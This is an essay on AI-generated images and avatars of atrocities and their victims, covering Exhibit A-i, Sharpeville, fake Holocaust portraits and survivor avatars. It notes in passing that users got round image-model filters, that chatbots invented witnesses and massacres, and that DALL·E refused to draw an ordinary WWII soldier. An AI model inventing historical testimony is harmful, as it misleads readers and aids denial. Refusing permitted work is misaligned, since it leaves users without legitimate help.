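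The imperfections in Amnesty's images were a poor way to prevent this. Critics took them as signs of carelessness, and a wrong flag suggests nobody checked the rest. Newer image models also make fewer obvious errors, so making a picture look odd enough to warn viewers now takes deliberate effort, and it is simpler to ask for an ink drawing.

The objection that generated images displace photographers is much weaker where nobody could take photographs, as was largely the case in the detention camps that Australia ran on Pacific islands.

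### Exhibit A-i

From 2012, Australia sent hundreds of asylum seekers who had arrived by boat to camps on Nauru and Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. It restricted journalists' access and at first banned mobile phones. In 2020 the law firm Maurice Blackburn began preparing a class action against the government. Fifty people came forward, and staff spent more than 300 hours recording their accounts. The class action collapsed after the High Court ruled in a similar case in 2021 that indefinite immigration detention was lawful.

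According to Maurice Blackburn, almost all the witnesses urged the firm to find another way to share their testimony. In April 2023 the firm presented 32 of the statements with 134 generated images as *Exhibit A-i*, in a book, on a website and at the Immigration Museum in Melbourne.

The advertising agency Howatson+Company entered key words from a central passage of each statement into Midjourney to get a first draft. A designer then spent up to a week with each refugee correcting details such as the colour of the tents, the plants and the guards' expressions. Mridula Amin, a photojournalist who had worked on Nauru, advised the team. Jennifer Kanis, the lawyer in charge, told Whiteman that using AI instead of commissioned artists gave the refugees more control over the result.

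The work was hard on them. One woman, whom ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* calls Arina, had trouble sleeping during the consultations and cried for two hours after seeing the first drafts. But she also concluded that the story needed images with that effect.

Some of the pictures are very violent. One shows a teenage boy with his mouth sewn shut in protest, and another shows a burning body face down on gravel. Those made from the statement of Saman, an Iranian refugee, show everyday hardships. He spent nights patching holes in a mosquito net, and officers fumigated tents without always checking whether anyone was inside. These pictures may well be more informative about what detention was like, and a teacher could show them to a class.

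The jury of the D&AD design awards decided that the project wasn't documentary photography, moved it to a conceptual category and shortlisted it there. Jess Crombie, who teaches ethics and communications in London, told Havlin that the images could arguably be more authentic than those of an outsider who photographs a place for a few days, because people with experience of the camps made the editorial decisions. The agency claims that the project reached more than 340 million people. It also presented the project to Australia's immigration minister.

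Brian Cassey, who had photographed asylum seekers on Manus Island three times, told Inside Imaging that the pictures looked "nothing like it". He was most offended by an image of a man hanging from a tree in a misty landscape that looked North American or European. Saman found the pictures made from his statement very close to reality. Both may be right, since they were probably judging different pictures.

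A witness's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. If doctored photographs can change people's memories of a royal wedding, a week of looking at lifelike drafts could change a refugee's memory of a camp. The lawyers had recorded the statements first, and anyone who copies the method should do the same, especially if the witness may have to testify in court.

The main weakness of *Exhibit A-i* is its photographic style. Maurice Blackburn's *Truth telling largest collection of offshore detention witness statements* calls the project a "photo-journalistic visual account", and the agency planned to place the images in stock libraries alongside real photojournalism. The Guardian identified the images it republished as AI-generated, but its captions also called them "photographs". The project's website added a disclaimer only after Inside Imaging had asked about ethics and Amnesty had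 been criticised.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, accepted that such images can be powerful but worried that they would help people dismiss real evidence. He also said that officials could use the same technology to show a milder version of the camps.

Kanis's argument about control is a good reason to use AI, but not to make the results look like photographs. Midjourney can also produce drawings, and the refugees could have corrected the tents and plants in those just as easily.

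### When pictures are missing or would put someone in danger

Makhortykh and colleagues made a more general case for generated memorial images in 2023. They suggest that digital memorials could use AI-generated content where no genuine material exists, or where genuine material might threaten the privacy or safety of victims or their relatives. AI-generated content costs much less than human work, so a community without a museum's budget could commemorate its dead. One of their examples is a memorial to the victims of Sobibor in the style of an oil painting, which a program made in seconds.

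They also oppose blanket bans on atrocity prompts, such as the one Bing Image Creator had at the time, and warn that these could push people towards models on the dark web.

The paper surveys possibilities without testing them, so it can't establish that generated memorials help anyone remember. It also describes serious risks, such as a convincing picture that leaves out one important detail or gives the perpetrators different faces. Models may also apply Western ideas of remembrance everywhere, so a memorial to victims of the Khmer Rouge might look like one in Berlin.

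The case for a drawing is strongest where real photographs exist but would expose someone. An artist or a model can work from the photograph, and a curator can check the drawing against it. The memorial can keep the original in a closed archive and mention it in the caption. Here the relatives want people to see the event and only need to keep a face private, so using a drawing doesn't conflict with respecting a community that has decided not to show its dead at all.

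Where no pictures exist, nobody can check a generated scene this way. The scene may still help people mourn, but mourners don't need it to look like a photograph, which is a reason to choose a painting like the Sobibor example.

An invented face may achieve little. The Norwegian charity A Drop in the Ocean used a generated close-up of a refugee girl in Greece for a fundraising campaign, saying it did so "to protect the real children". Jumbert (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, doubts that such a picture can keep moving people who know the girl doesn't exist, and asks what will happen once viewers have fewer real pictures to relate the artificial ones to. Nobody knows yet, but a memorial that has even one real photograph or object should give it the most prominent place.

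### Three witnesses and no photographs

Suppose a newsroom has three accounts of a massacre in a village and asks a model for a lifelike picture of the shooting. A miller watched from an upstairs window. A teacher stood among the villagers and escaped. A shepherd heard the shots and came down from the hills an hour later. The model should begin by comparing what they say:

| Detail | Miller | Teacher | Shepherd | How to use it |
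|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | School wall | School wall | Found bodies at the school wall | Mark it on the map |
| Time | Soon after sunrise | About 7 | Heard shots before 8 | "Early morning" |
| Soldiers | Green uniforms | Green uniforms, saw no badges | Saw none | Plain figures from behind |
| Trucks | Two, near the mill | Two | Tyre tracks only | Shaded area near the mill |
| Dead | "About twenty" | Did not count | Counted 31 | Give both numbers in the text |

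The witnesses agree on the place and roughly on the time. Their agreement counts for more if they haven't discussed the killings with one another, so the model should ask the editor about that. The counts of twenty and thirty-one bodies may not conflict, because the miller could have seen only part of the wall. But a photorealistic image would have to show a specific number of bodies, and readers would remember it.

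The model should therefore decline to make the lifelike picture and explain why in a sentence. It can offer a map of the village with the school, the mill and the road, and a short timeline. It can place exact quotations from the witnesses' statements beside these. If the newsroom had satellite images or bullet marks to measure, investigators could attempt a forensic reconstruction, but three statements alone don't support one.

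If the editor still wants a scene, the model can make an ink drawing of the moment before the shooting, with villagers against the wall and soldiers seen from behind. Drawing the soldiers from the front without badges would imply that they wore none, when the teacher just didn't see any. The drawing doesn't need to show wounds, because the text can state how people died.

The viewpoint can also identify a witness. A view from the miller's window would be accurate, but it would reveal to the soldiers which house the witness was in. A line on the map tracing the teacher's escape would carry the same risk. The model should warn the editor about this before drawing anything, choose a viewpoint where no witness stood, and, if the village is small, leave the witnesses' occupations out of the published text.

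Once the newsroom has stored the teacher's full statement, a reporter can show the teacher the drawing and ask what is wrong with it. Then the model can write the caption: "Drawing made with AI from witness accounts. This newspaper knows of no photographs of the killings. The soldiers' positions are approximate."

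## Checking the historical details

In the village example, the teacher can correct the drawing because the teacher was there. For most atrocities, nobody who saw the event will see the draft, so someone has to check it against records. This is necessary even when the image is honestly labeled. Readers who see "Drawing made with AI" know that no camera recorded the scene, but they could still believe that the soldiers wore the helmets shown.

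### Common errors

Objects from the wrong period are the easiest errors to count. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, who found the laptop in a 1930s scene, had a language model list objects that would be out of place for each prompt. Three vision models then voted on whether each object appeared. The vote flagged 25 percent of the 1930s images and 20 percent of the nineteenth-century images from Stable Diffusion 3, the worst of the three generators. These rates are rough because the vote agreed with human judges only 75 percent of the time. They also leave out any object that wasn't on the list, so a list of headphones and vacuum cleaners would miss a 1943 badge on a 1939 tunic.

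Many of these errors seem to have come from the activity in the prompt. Prompts about listening to music, for example, tended to produce modern audio equipment whatever the century. A prompt about police firing on protesters might similarly produce riot shields from recent news pictures.

Generators also get places wrong. When Makhortykh and Bareikytė prompted Midjourney for images of Ukrainian cities at war, it put snow-capped mountains behind some southern cities, where there are none. Most viewers elsewhere would miss this error, which residents would notice at once.

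An image that softens suffering is harder to spot because every object in it may be correct. Images from the same test showed few people and almost no dead or wounded, so neither the killers nor their victims were visible. AAP's *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* describes a generated picture, captioned "liberation of the Auschwitz camp", in which the prisoners are well clothed and well fed. The University of Waikato's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* describes open-ended requests to OpenAI's Sora for scenes from New Zealand's past. Repeating the same prompts produced nearly identical images, which supported the myth that colonisation was benevolent.

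Some scenes in generated pictures may come from films. Image models learn from pictures scraped from the web, where stills from *Schindler's List*, which is mostly in black and white, appear alongside archive photographs. Nobody seems to have measured how often generated pictures reproduce a film's staging, but a checker who recognises a composition should find its source before treating it as typical of the period.

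A model can also depict a less famous atrocity with imagery from a more famous one. A 2024 UNESCO report found that 60 to 80 percent of the top image results for the Holocaust on search engines showed Auschwitz-Birkenau, according to IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*. If a model's training images are similarly skewed, a prompt for a mass shooting in a Lithuanian forest might produce barbed wire and railway tracks, although the killers there shot people at open pits.

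### Invented events and plausible atmosphere

The UNESCO report also gives examples of fabrications by chatbots. ChatGPT described "Holocaust by drowning" campaigns in which the Nazis supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, made up quotations from witnesses. The drowning story is dangerous partly because it resembles a real crime. In Budapest, Hungarian fascists shot Jews on the bank of the Danube so that their bodies fell into the river, and a user who vaguely remembered this might accept the invented version.

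These examples come from early chatbots and aren't evidence about current ones. UNESCO's advice to museums and archives is more relevant today. The Art Newspaper reported that UNESCO asked them to keep digitising their collections and to work with technology companies on training models.

The most detailed count of such errors for lesser-known atrocities also comes from a test of early chatbots. In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026, *High-Risk Memories?*) asked ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from historians' work. Even the best combination of chatbot and language fully matched the baseline only about half the time.

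Answers about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where the Germans shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, were usually accurate. Answers about the Lviv pogrom and the massacre at Liubar were less accurate. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers when asked in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material, such as wrong dates and testimony from witnesses who never existed.

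The researchers put each question to each chatbot only once per language, so chance may explain some of the differences. Current models would surely do much better, but the gap between famous and obscure crimes probably remains, because models have fewer sources on the obscure ones. This problem affects pictures too, because the chat model may add an invented detail when it rewrites the user's prompt for the image generator.

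A picture can also mislead without containing a false statement. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Todd Presner and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, accept that language models often describe well-documented events accurately, but report that they also leave things out, sanitise language, use stereotypes and tend to end on hope. They call the result "Holocaust vibe", an account that feels right although its accuracy is "coincidental, not foundational".

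The essay summarises earlier research on language models but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The idea also applies easily to pictures. A lone figure at a snowy fence may evoke the Holocaust for most viewers, but a checker has to ask which camp it is, in which month, and whether a guard would have shot a prisoner for standing there.

Jana Keck, a digital historian at the German Historical Institute Washington, writes in Lee and colleagues' collection about cultural institutions that use image models to fill gaps in the record. Keck reports that the models repeatedly turn women into implausibly young girls who are white, slim and often subtly sexualised. Keck doesn't name the projects because the aim isn't to blame them, but this means readers can't check how common the errors are.

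Keck concludes that institutions shouldn't use current tools to imagine what nobody can see. The first of Keck's three recommendations is to make no Holocaust pictures with diffusion models such as Midjourney. Keck prefers human art based on testimony and research, such as the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil's drawings of her grandfather, a survivor.

Human artists make mistakes too, but they can explain their choices. A fact-checker can ask a costume designer why an officer wears a particular cap. Nobody chose the cap in a generated picture, so only outside evidence can justify it. In the same collection, Victoria Richardson-Walden, who directs a digital memory lab at the University of Sussex, argues that filmmakers select and arrange what viewers see to convey something about the past. Midjourney instead calculates a picture from visual conventions that it has detached from their cultural context,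 which is why she calls the results "post-representational".

Richardson-Walden also tried Midjourney and DALL·E directly. *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* reports that the two models' filters made Holocaust-related images difficult to produce in 2024, but that users could easily get around some of the filters, with "questionable results". The article gives examples of errors but does not count them. Nobody has done so, perhaps partly because refusals leave researchers with few ordinary results to study. According to Computer Weekly, a briefing from Richardson-Walden's lab found that commercial image models refused almost every Holocaust prompt.

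No published test seems to measure how accurately the image models of 2026 depict the Holocaust or any other atrocity. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) scores history by whether a picture reflects the "iconic elements" of a period, such as its clothing and architecture. A picture of the wrong camp could still score well, because barbed wire and striped uniforms are iconic.

### Gemini's German soldiers

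In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi period received images of people of various ethnicities in German uniform. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

There was a good reason for the tuning. In tests that OpenAI published in 2025, 90 percent of the people its older model DALL·E 3 drew were white when the prompts described individuals without specifying race. Varying race makes sense for a prompt like "a doctor". But the Nazi state murdered people on racial grounds, and a picture that makes its army look diverse hides the ideology behind its crimes.

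The checker needs to know which unit a picture of soldiers is supposed to show. A rule that every German soldier must be white would occasionally fail, since the German army had an Indian Legion, recruited mostly from prisoners of war. Refusing to draw soldiers doesn't solve the problem either. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* reports that DALL·E declined to draw an American soldier of the Second World War because the picture might glorify or trivialise a sensitive subject.

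OpenAI tested for errors like Gemini's when it released the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. It used prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the people's demographic attributes are known from history, and measured how often the images matched them. GPT-4o scored 97 percent, against 92 percent for DALL·E 3. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to improve.

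That score is evidence that OpenAI had largely fixed one kind of error. The test didn't cover uniforms, places or events. A picture of German soldiers burning a village could get full marks for the soldiers' faces even if their uniforms were from the previous war and the German army never reached that village. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0, from April 2026, includes no test of historical accuracy.

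### Whether a web search solves the problem

Images 2.0 can search the web before drawing, which should prevent many simple mistakes. For example, it can look up the date of a massacre instead of relying on what it learned in training.

In experiments, looking up facts and reference pictures has helped some image generators more than others. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, trained an agent to find this material and pass it to a generator. On prompts that required outside knowledge, including some about history, the agent raised the score of the open model Qwen-Image by about 16 points. Google's stronger Nano Banana Pro gained only about 3 points.

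Feng and colleagues also found that searching text alone often leads to inaccurate visual details. An article may mention armoured cars, for example, without showing one. Even when the agent had found the right information, weaker generators sometimes drew it wrong. The scores should be read with some caution because Nano Banana Pro had also made the reference pictures. People checked the samples, but a generated picture would be a poor standard for judging depictions of an atrocity.

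Finding the right reference is difficult too. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts based on news from July 2026 for *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*. They tested existing search systems, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the best found a correct reference picture for 51.5 percent of the prompts. The prompts concern subjects such as sport, fashion and new products, and the researchers kept only searches where at least half the results showed the wrong thing, so the figure doesn't measure how well search works for historical events. But a search for one massacre can easily return pictures of another in the same region, as well as fakes of both.

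Li and colleagues trained a much smaller model that reached 67.2 percent. It first reads about the subject to establish what it should look like, then compares candidate pictures with those facts and with one another. This order also makes sense for atrocities. Comparing the pictures with one another is the weak point, because many pages may have copied the same mistake.

A model could also inspect its own finished picture, but research gives reasons not to rely on this. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can detect that someone has added, removed or replaced something in a photograph, painting or film still. According to its title, models "Remember Canonical Images Instead of Seeing Them". A model might therefore recognise a scene as Sharpeville and describe the famous photographs instead of the picture it generated.

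*AnachroBench* (2026) tests models on photographs from 1870 to 1929 with objects from a later time inserted. It leaves out objects that didn't look distinctive enough, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can spot a subtle error such as a wrong badge. Narrow questions such as "How many armoured vehicles are there?" are probably safer than general ones such as "Is this accurate?", which the model may answer from memory instead of looking at the picture.

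### Documented, inferred or invented

In a better procedure, the model lists every detail the picture would show before drawing anything, and labels each one. A detail is *documented* if a named source states or shows it, and *inferred* if it follows from documented facts and the model can write down how. Any other detail is *invented*.

The list also has to record who is the source of each detail. Perpetrators produce documents too, so if the police reported that the victims had weapons, the list should record this only as a police claim. If other evidence contradicts the claim, the weapons don't belong in the image.

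The model can keep documented details, and it can usually keep inferred ones if the caption or an accompanying note explains them. It should remove any invented detail that affects who did what to whom, how, or how many people suffered. It can leave other invented details vague, for example by drawing faces without individual features.

*What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (2026), which evaluates pictures made from oral histories, uses a similar check. A step called the Fact Guard compares the planned scenes with the interview transcript. It flags unsupported claims, changed countries, details from the wrong era and "altered agency", which would include a victim shown as a bystander. But its instructions allow "minor visual reconstruction", which is too lenient for an atrocity, where a small badge can identify the killers. It also runs before the picture is made, so someone still has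 to check the finished picture against the list.

The model can prepare the list, but a person who knows the event should approve the marks. This takes time, so a museum with only one historian available for one afternoon would do better to ask for a simple drawing than a photorealistic image.

### Sharpeville, 21 March 1960

On 21 March 1960, police in apartheid South Africa fired on a crowd at Sharpeville that was protesting against the identity documents Black people had to carry. Ian Berry photographed the shooting for *Drum* magazine, and a museum should show those photographs first. It might also want to hang a drawing beside them that shows where the crowd and the police were just before the first shot.

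Most of the details come from two accounts. The historians Nancy Clark and William Worger, writing in The Conversation in November 2023, used almost 300 witness statements along with police testimony, trial evidence and medical records. Daily Maverick retells the eyewitness account of Humphrey Tyler, a journalist who was there with Berry.

| Detail | Evidence | Mark | What to draw or write |
|---|---|---|---|
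| Time of day | Clark and Worger: police opened fire at 1.40 pm | Documented | Daylight |
| Crowd | Clark and Worger: about 4,000. Tyler and Berry: perhaps 3,000 | Documented, estimates differ | Let the crowd run past the edge of the drawing |
| Mood | Tyler: cheerful people, children playing | Documented | Relaxed adults and some children |
| Weapons in the crowd | Police claimed there were many. Tyler and Berry's photographs contradict this | Police claim only | None |
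| Police with machine guns | Clark and Worger: at least 13 white policemen with Sten guns | Documented | White gunmen, 3 to 5 metres from the crowd |
| Armoured vehicles | Clark and Worger: five Saracens. Tyler: around the police station | Number documented, exact positions inferred | Copy the six-wheeled type from photographs |
| Houses | Clark and Worger: standard four-roomed houses in the township | Inferred for this view | Include only if a map puts them there |
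| Sky and shadows | Neither account describes them | Invented until someone checks Berry's photographs | Leave the sky plain |
| Faces | No portrait of each person to work from | Invented | No individual features |
| Deaths | Police: 69. Clark and Worger: at least 91 | Documented, later revised | Give both figures in the text |

The row on weapons matters most, because the police justified the shooting by saying that the crowd had carried "ferocious weapons" and left them behind. Tyler saw only shoes, hats and a few bicycles among the bodies, and Berry's photographs confirmed this. A generator that put sticks in people's hands to make the protest look lively would depict the police version of events.

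The row on the gunmen shows why a general rule about ethnicity isn't enough. Varying the ethnicity of the men with Sten guns would contradict the evidence. But African policemen also worked in Sharpeville, so showing the whole police force as white would also be wrong. If the drawing shows other officers, the museum needs to find out who stood where.

The details also have to fit the chosen moment. Tyler saw one policeman fire from the roof of an armoured car, sweeping his gun across the people running away. That is well documented, but it happened after the first shot. Clark and Worger found that over three quarters of the victims were shot in the back as they fled. A drawing of the crowd still facing the police can't show this, so the panel text should include it.

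### Sixty-nine or ninety-one

For more than sixty years, nearly everyone used the police figures for Sharpeville of 69 dead and about 180 injured. Clark and Worger went through autopsy and medical records that the apartheid government had kept closed, and counted at least 91 dead. They had good reason to prefer these records, because doctors had filled in a form for each victim and the police had an interest in a low number.

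The number of injured is less clear. Clark and Worger's article gives 281, but Daily Maverick (2023), reporting on the same research, gives at least 238. AT News' *Contested Narratives on Geelbooi Mofokeng and the Sharpeville Massacre* also gives 238. Unless the museum can ask the historians, "at least 238" is the safer wording because it fits both figures.

The old death toll is still in use. Loudon (2024), reviewing Clark and Worger's book, begins with the 69 deaths that readers "know—or think they know" about. Roberts reports in *Remembering Sharpeville is a cue to continue the struggle against ‘rampant’ racism* that people laid flowers at the graves of "the 69" in March 2026, but notes that the toll may be higher. Sharpeville residents had already used the new research in 2023 to update the names on a memorial wall in Pretoria.

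A model that follows the majority of pages will probably give the death toll as 69. Searching may not help, because decades of articles repeat the police count and only a few recent ones correct it. The model should trace each figure to its source and check whether anyone has revised it. The panel could then read: "Police killed at least 91 people, according to research published in 2023. The official figure was 69."

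When the drawing comes back, someone at the museum should check it against the table again, row by row. If it shows six Saracens, or a line of riot shields that no source mentions, it should be revised. The museum should keep the completed table with the drawing so the next curator can see which source each detail depends on and correct the details when new records turn up.

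## Picturing named victims and survivors

A portrait of a named victim has to show a face, unlike the drawing of Sharpeville, which can leave faces blank because it only has to show where people were standing. If a model invents the face, the picture attaches a real person's name to someone who never existed, and often only the family can tell that the face is wrong.

### False faces with true names

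In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial complained about a Facebook page called "90's History", which copied the Memorial's posts about victims of the camp, reworded the facts and replaced the photographs with generated portraits. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* describes several of these portraits. The Memorial had posted a grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942, and the page showed a polished, stylised face instead. For Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered at Auschwitz, the page showed an invented birthday scene with a cake.

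Waterman-de Jong's false portrait wasn't needed, since the post that the page had copied included the real one. The birthday scene is harder to disprove because Léon presumably had birthdays. But viewers who are moved by the scene are mourning a moment that somebody made up, and they may remember it better than the few known facts about him.

The Memorial called the pictures "a profound act of disrespect". JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* quotes it as adding that nobody needs to make the tragedy more emotional or more "shareable". The Memorial also reported the page to Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta replied that the content didn't violate its policies and would stay up. According to Axelrod's *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?*, some of the posts had gone by 2026, but new ones had appeared.

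In other posts, the victim is made up as well as the face. The Facebook page "Timeless Tales" posted a tribute to a "Hershel Rubin" who supposedly died in Treblinka and had liked feeding the family goat. Axelrod found no victim of that name in Yad Vashem's database. The database is incomplete, so the missing name doesn't prove he was invented, but the generated face makes that very likely. A made-up victim helps deniers but, unlike the false portrait of Waterman-de Jong, doesn't misrepresent a real person.

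Some of the people shown in such posts are still alive and can dispute them. For the Australian fact-check published in August 2026, Summers asked Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland, about a post with a vintage-looking picture that supposedly showed him aged eight. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said of the post. He said the picture looked nothing like him and that he had worn glasses at that age. The text also wrongly said that he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Auschwitz. He was born in a different country and a different year, and his family's train never reached the camp because bombs had hit a bridge. Kraus had published a memoir about this in 2020.

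Relatives of two survivors who have died, Olga Horak and Eddie Jaku, also rejected the pictures. The portrait of another survivor, Regina Zielinski, seemed to be based on a different survivor, so it may have misused both people.

Some of the posts carried an "AI content" label and many did not, but a label on the picture wouldn't have corrected the false story about Kraus. Meta's own verification tool identified the picture as generated, so detection wasn't the main obstacle, at least in his case. Most of the accounts were run from Pakistan, apparently to attract clicks. In an open letter hosted by GedenkstättenForum (2026), German memorials call for protecting survivors and their descendants from strangers who exploit their life stories for profit.

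### How far to alter a real portrait

A family or museum that has a real photograph may only want to improve it. Some edits are nearly harmless, such as removing a scratch from the background, but others change what the photograph records about the person. A 2021 scandal over Cambodian prison portraits involved several edits of the second kind.

Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge, the communist regime ruling Cambodia, imprisoned some 18,000 people in S-21, or Tuol Sleng, a former school in Phnom Penh. Nearly all of them died. Guards brought the prisoners in blindfolded, and photographers took their portraits moments after removing the blindfolds, according to Mydans in *Cambodians demand apology for Khmer Rouge images with smiling faces*. The site is now a museum that displays the portraits on large panels.

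On 9 April 2021 Vice published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who had coloured some of these portraits to "humanize the tragedy". Several of the prisoners were smiling in his versions. Loughrey told Vice that in 100 images he had looked at, women tended to smile more than men, and suggested that they were nervous or trying to be friendly with their captors. But the Cambodian news site VOD checked the museum's originals and found that none of the women who smiled in Loughrey's versions had been smiling, and only one man had a smirk. The edits had therefore created false evidence about how women behaved towards their killers.

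In *Some photographs should be left alone from manipulation*, Lloyd (2021), who colours photographs professionally, laid the new versions over the museum's scans. In one portrait, a smile had been added and a cable removed, and a smudge on the wall now looked like a bloody handprint. Several faces also had detail that wasn't in the original. Lloyd then made a similar alteration to an unsmiling portrait from 1941, using phone apps and a few minutes' work in Photoshop. Such changes were already easy to make before current image models existed.

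Cambodia's culture ministry quickly demanded that Loughrey and Vice take the pictures down, saying that they harmed the victims' dignity and violated the rights of the museum, which owned the photographs. It threatened legal action, citing the country's 2005 Archives Act, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Photo restorer who added smiles to Cambodian genocide victims violated the law* (2021). Norng Chan Phal, who survived the prison as a small child, said that its victims "never had a chance to smile". Bou Meng, another survivor, still carried a small copy of the portrait of his wife, whom the Khmer Rouge killed there. He wanted Loughrey to apologise to him and to the Cambodian people.

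Vice removed the article within days. A week after publication, it apologised to the victims' families and to Cambodian communities in its *Editorial statement regarding photographs of Khmer Rouge victims* (2021).

A careful edit is little use if the person in the portrait is misidentified, as happened in one of the worst errors. Lydia Chim recognised her uncle, Khva Leang, in a portrait whose faint smirk she believed was genuine. The article called him Bora and said he was a farmer whom the guards had electrocuted and set on fire, and whose son had contacted Loughrey. In fact he was a primary school teacher, and his only children had died. Chim wrote that it was "gut-wrenching" to read the story and imagine that she might have a cousin she had never known about.

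The original portraits are also easy to misread. Theary Seng, a survivor of the regime, objected to the colouring because the victims' humanity was already there in their "haunting eyes" and "defiant looks". Vann Nath, who survived S-21 and died in 2011, thought the expressions that moved people were just shock from the flash. If he was right, viewers should be wary of reading defiance into the portraits, but that would not support Loughrey's edits, because he put invented smiles on faces that really showed shock.

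Colouring a prisoner's portrait could make a shadow on a cheek look like a bruise, or hide a real bruise, even though colouring seems milder than changing an expression. Good colourisers research uniforms and fabrics and consult experts, but Jean-Sien Kin, a designer who used to work for the museum, told Lloyd that Loughrey could only have picked the colours by his own taste.

In June 2025 the World Jewish Congress posted a 23-second AI animation in which Anne Frank, sitting at a desk, smiles, looks down and starts to write. About 16,000 people responded with likes or similar reactions. Cory Weiss, who worked on it, told Axelrod that making her speak or changing the context would have crossed a line. Yves Kugelmann of the Anne Frank Fonds, the Swiss foundation that looks after her legacy, objected that in ten years nobody would know which footage was real. This is a serious worry because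 only one genuine film of her is known. The smile is less of a problem than the smiles in the S-21 images, since Anne Frank smiles in several real photographs.

How much alteration is acceptable depends partly on who took the photograph and why. The German city of Fulda has animated portraits of 12 Jewish residents from before the war for a travelling exhibition, after its commissioner for Jewish life consulted the Jewish community. The exhibition is meant to draw attention to the ordinary lives those residents led. A portrait taken by a prison guard records what the guard's organisation was doing to the prisoner, so even a well-meant alteration hides part of the crime. Lloyd's view that some photographs should be left alone is right for portraits taken by guards.

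A model asked to alter a victim's portrait could therefore work from something like this:

| Change | What it may add | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of scratches and tears | Little, unless the damage crosses the face | Help, and keep the original with the result |
| Sharpening or enlarging | Facial features the camera never recorded | Leave the face alone or warn about it |
| Colour | Guesses about skin, eyes, clothes and injuries | Help with family photographs, not with prison or camp portraits |
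| Animation | Movement and a series of new expressions | Help only with permission, and without speech |
| A different expression | A feeling the person didn't show | Decline |

### Recorded answers and new sentences

The same problem arises with survivors' words. Since few survivors are still alive to visit schools, several institutions have made interactive versions of them that can answer questions. Some play back what a survivor said, while others can produce sentences the survivor never said.

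Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation in Los Angeles, answers questions with recordings of survivors. Interviewers film a survivor answering hundreds of questions over several days. When a pupil asks a question, software transcribes it, compares it with the questions in the collection and plays the answer that fits best. It can pick the wrong clip. For example, a pupil who asks whether the survivor ever went back to the camp might hear about going back to a home town. But the survivor did say those words, and staff can find and correct the mismatch. A historian can also check every clip in the collection, even if there are a thousand.

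An avatar driven by a language model can answer questions the survivor was never asked. The model composes a reply from its training and whatever biography its makers supply, then other software speaks it in an imitation of the survivor's voice and moves the lips to match. If a visitor asks about last week's election, the avatar will probably give an opinion. A recording of the survivor can't answer that question, but the visitor at least learns something true about the limits of the testimony.

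Institutions' descriptions of their projects don't always make clear whether AI retrieves a survivor's answers or generates them. "Tell Me, Inge …" lets users question the German survivor Inge Auerbacher. Axelrod writes that AI finds the most appropriate answers in Auerbacher's oral history, but also that AI partly generates them. The avatar speaks only German and English, the languages Auerbacher knows. Yfat Barak-Cheney of the World Jewish Congress explained that if it spoke others, someone might later call the whole interview fake. Subtitles would reach much of the same audience without that risk.

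In Essen, the HOLO-VOICES project presents survivors as holograms that use AI to answer questions. BTA's *Germany Holocaust Hologram* (2026) has pictures of the 90-year-old survivor Eva Weyl and of her hologram. Weyl can watch the hologram and object if an answer is wrong. After she dies, its operators will have only her recordings to check its answers against, which is a good reason to keep the recordings complete and unedited.

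### The avatar of Jeanette Wolff

In 2026, Germany's Social Democrats (SPD) used AI to depict Jeanette Wolff speaking. Wolff, a Jewish SPD politician who survived the Nazi camps and later sat in the Bundestag, died in 1976, so she could not check the depiction. Ginsburg describes an elderly woman who sits almost motionless while two of her fingers keep twitching. In a calm, nearly ghostly voice, she introduces herself as the only female concentration camp survivor to enter the Bundestag and says she lost almost her entire family in the Holocaust.

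Wolff couldn't have known who would enter the Bundestag in the fifty years after her death. Even if the statement is correct, it was written by someone today, and a narrator could have said it just as well.

There is a case for the video, since few people today know who Wolff was and some viewers who commented on social media were moved by it. The SPD's parliamentary group in the Bundestag has argued more generally that digital media can make it easier for people to learn about the Nazi period, citing the survivor Tova Friedman, who uses social media with her grandson Aron. Her example is good evidence that survivors can reach young people online, but only weak support for an avatar, because Friedman chooses her own words. Barak-Cheney argues more broadly that remembrance organisations will fall far behind if they don't use AI at all.

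The case against the AI clone of Wolff is stronger. The real Wolff was full of contradictions, according to the caption under her photograph in Ginsburg's essay, while her clone recites fashionable phrases. The newspaper's summary of the essay also mentions historical errors and accuses the SPD of ignoring the EU's AI regulation. The SPD has an obvious interest in a Wolff who sounds like today's party. When she was alive, she could have disagreed with the party or refused to appear.

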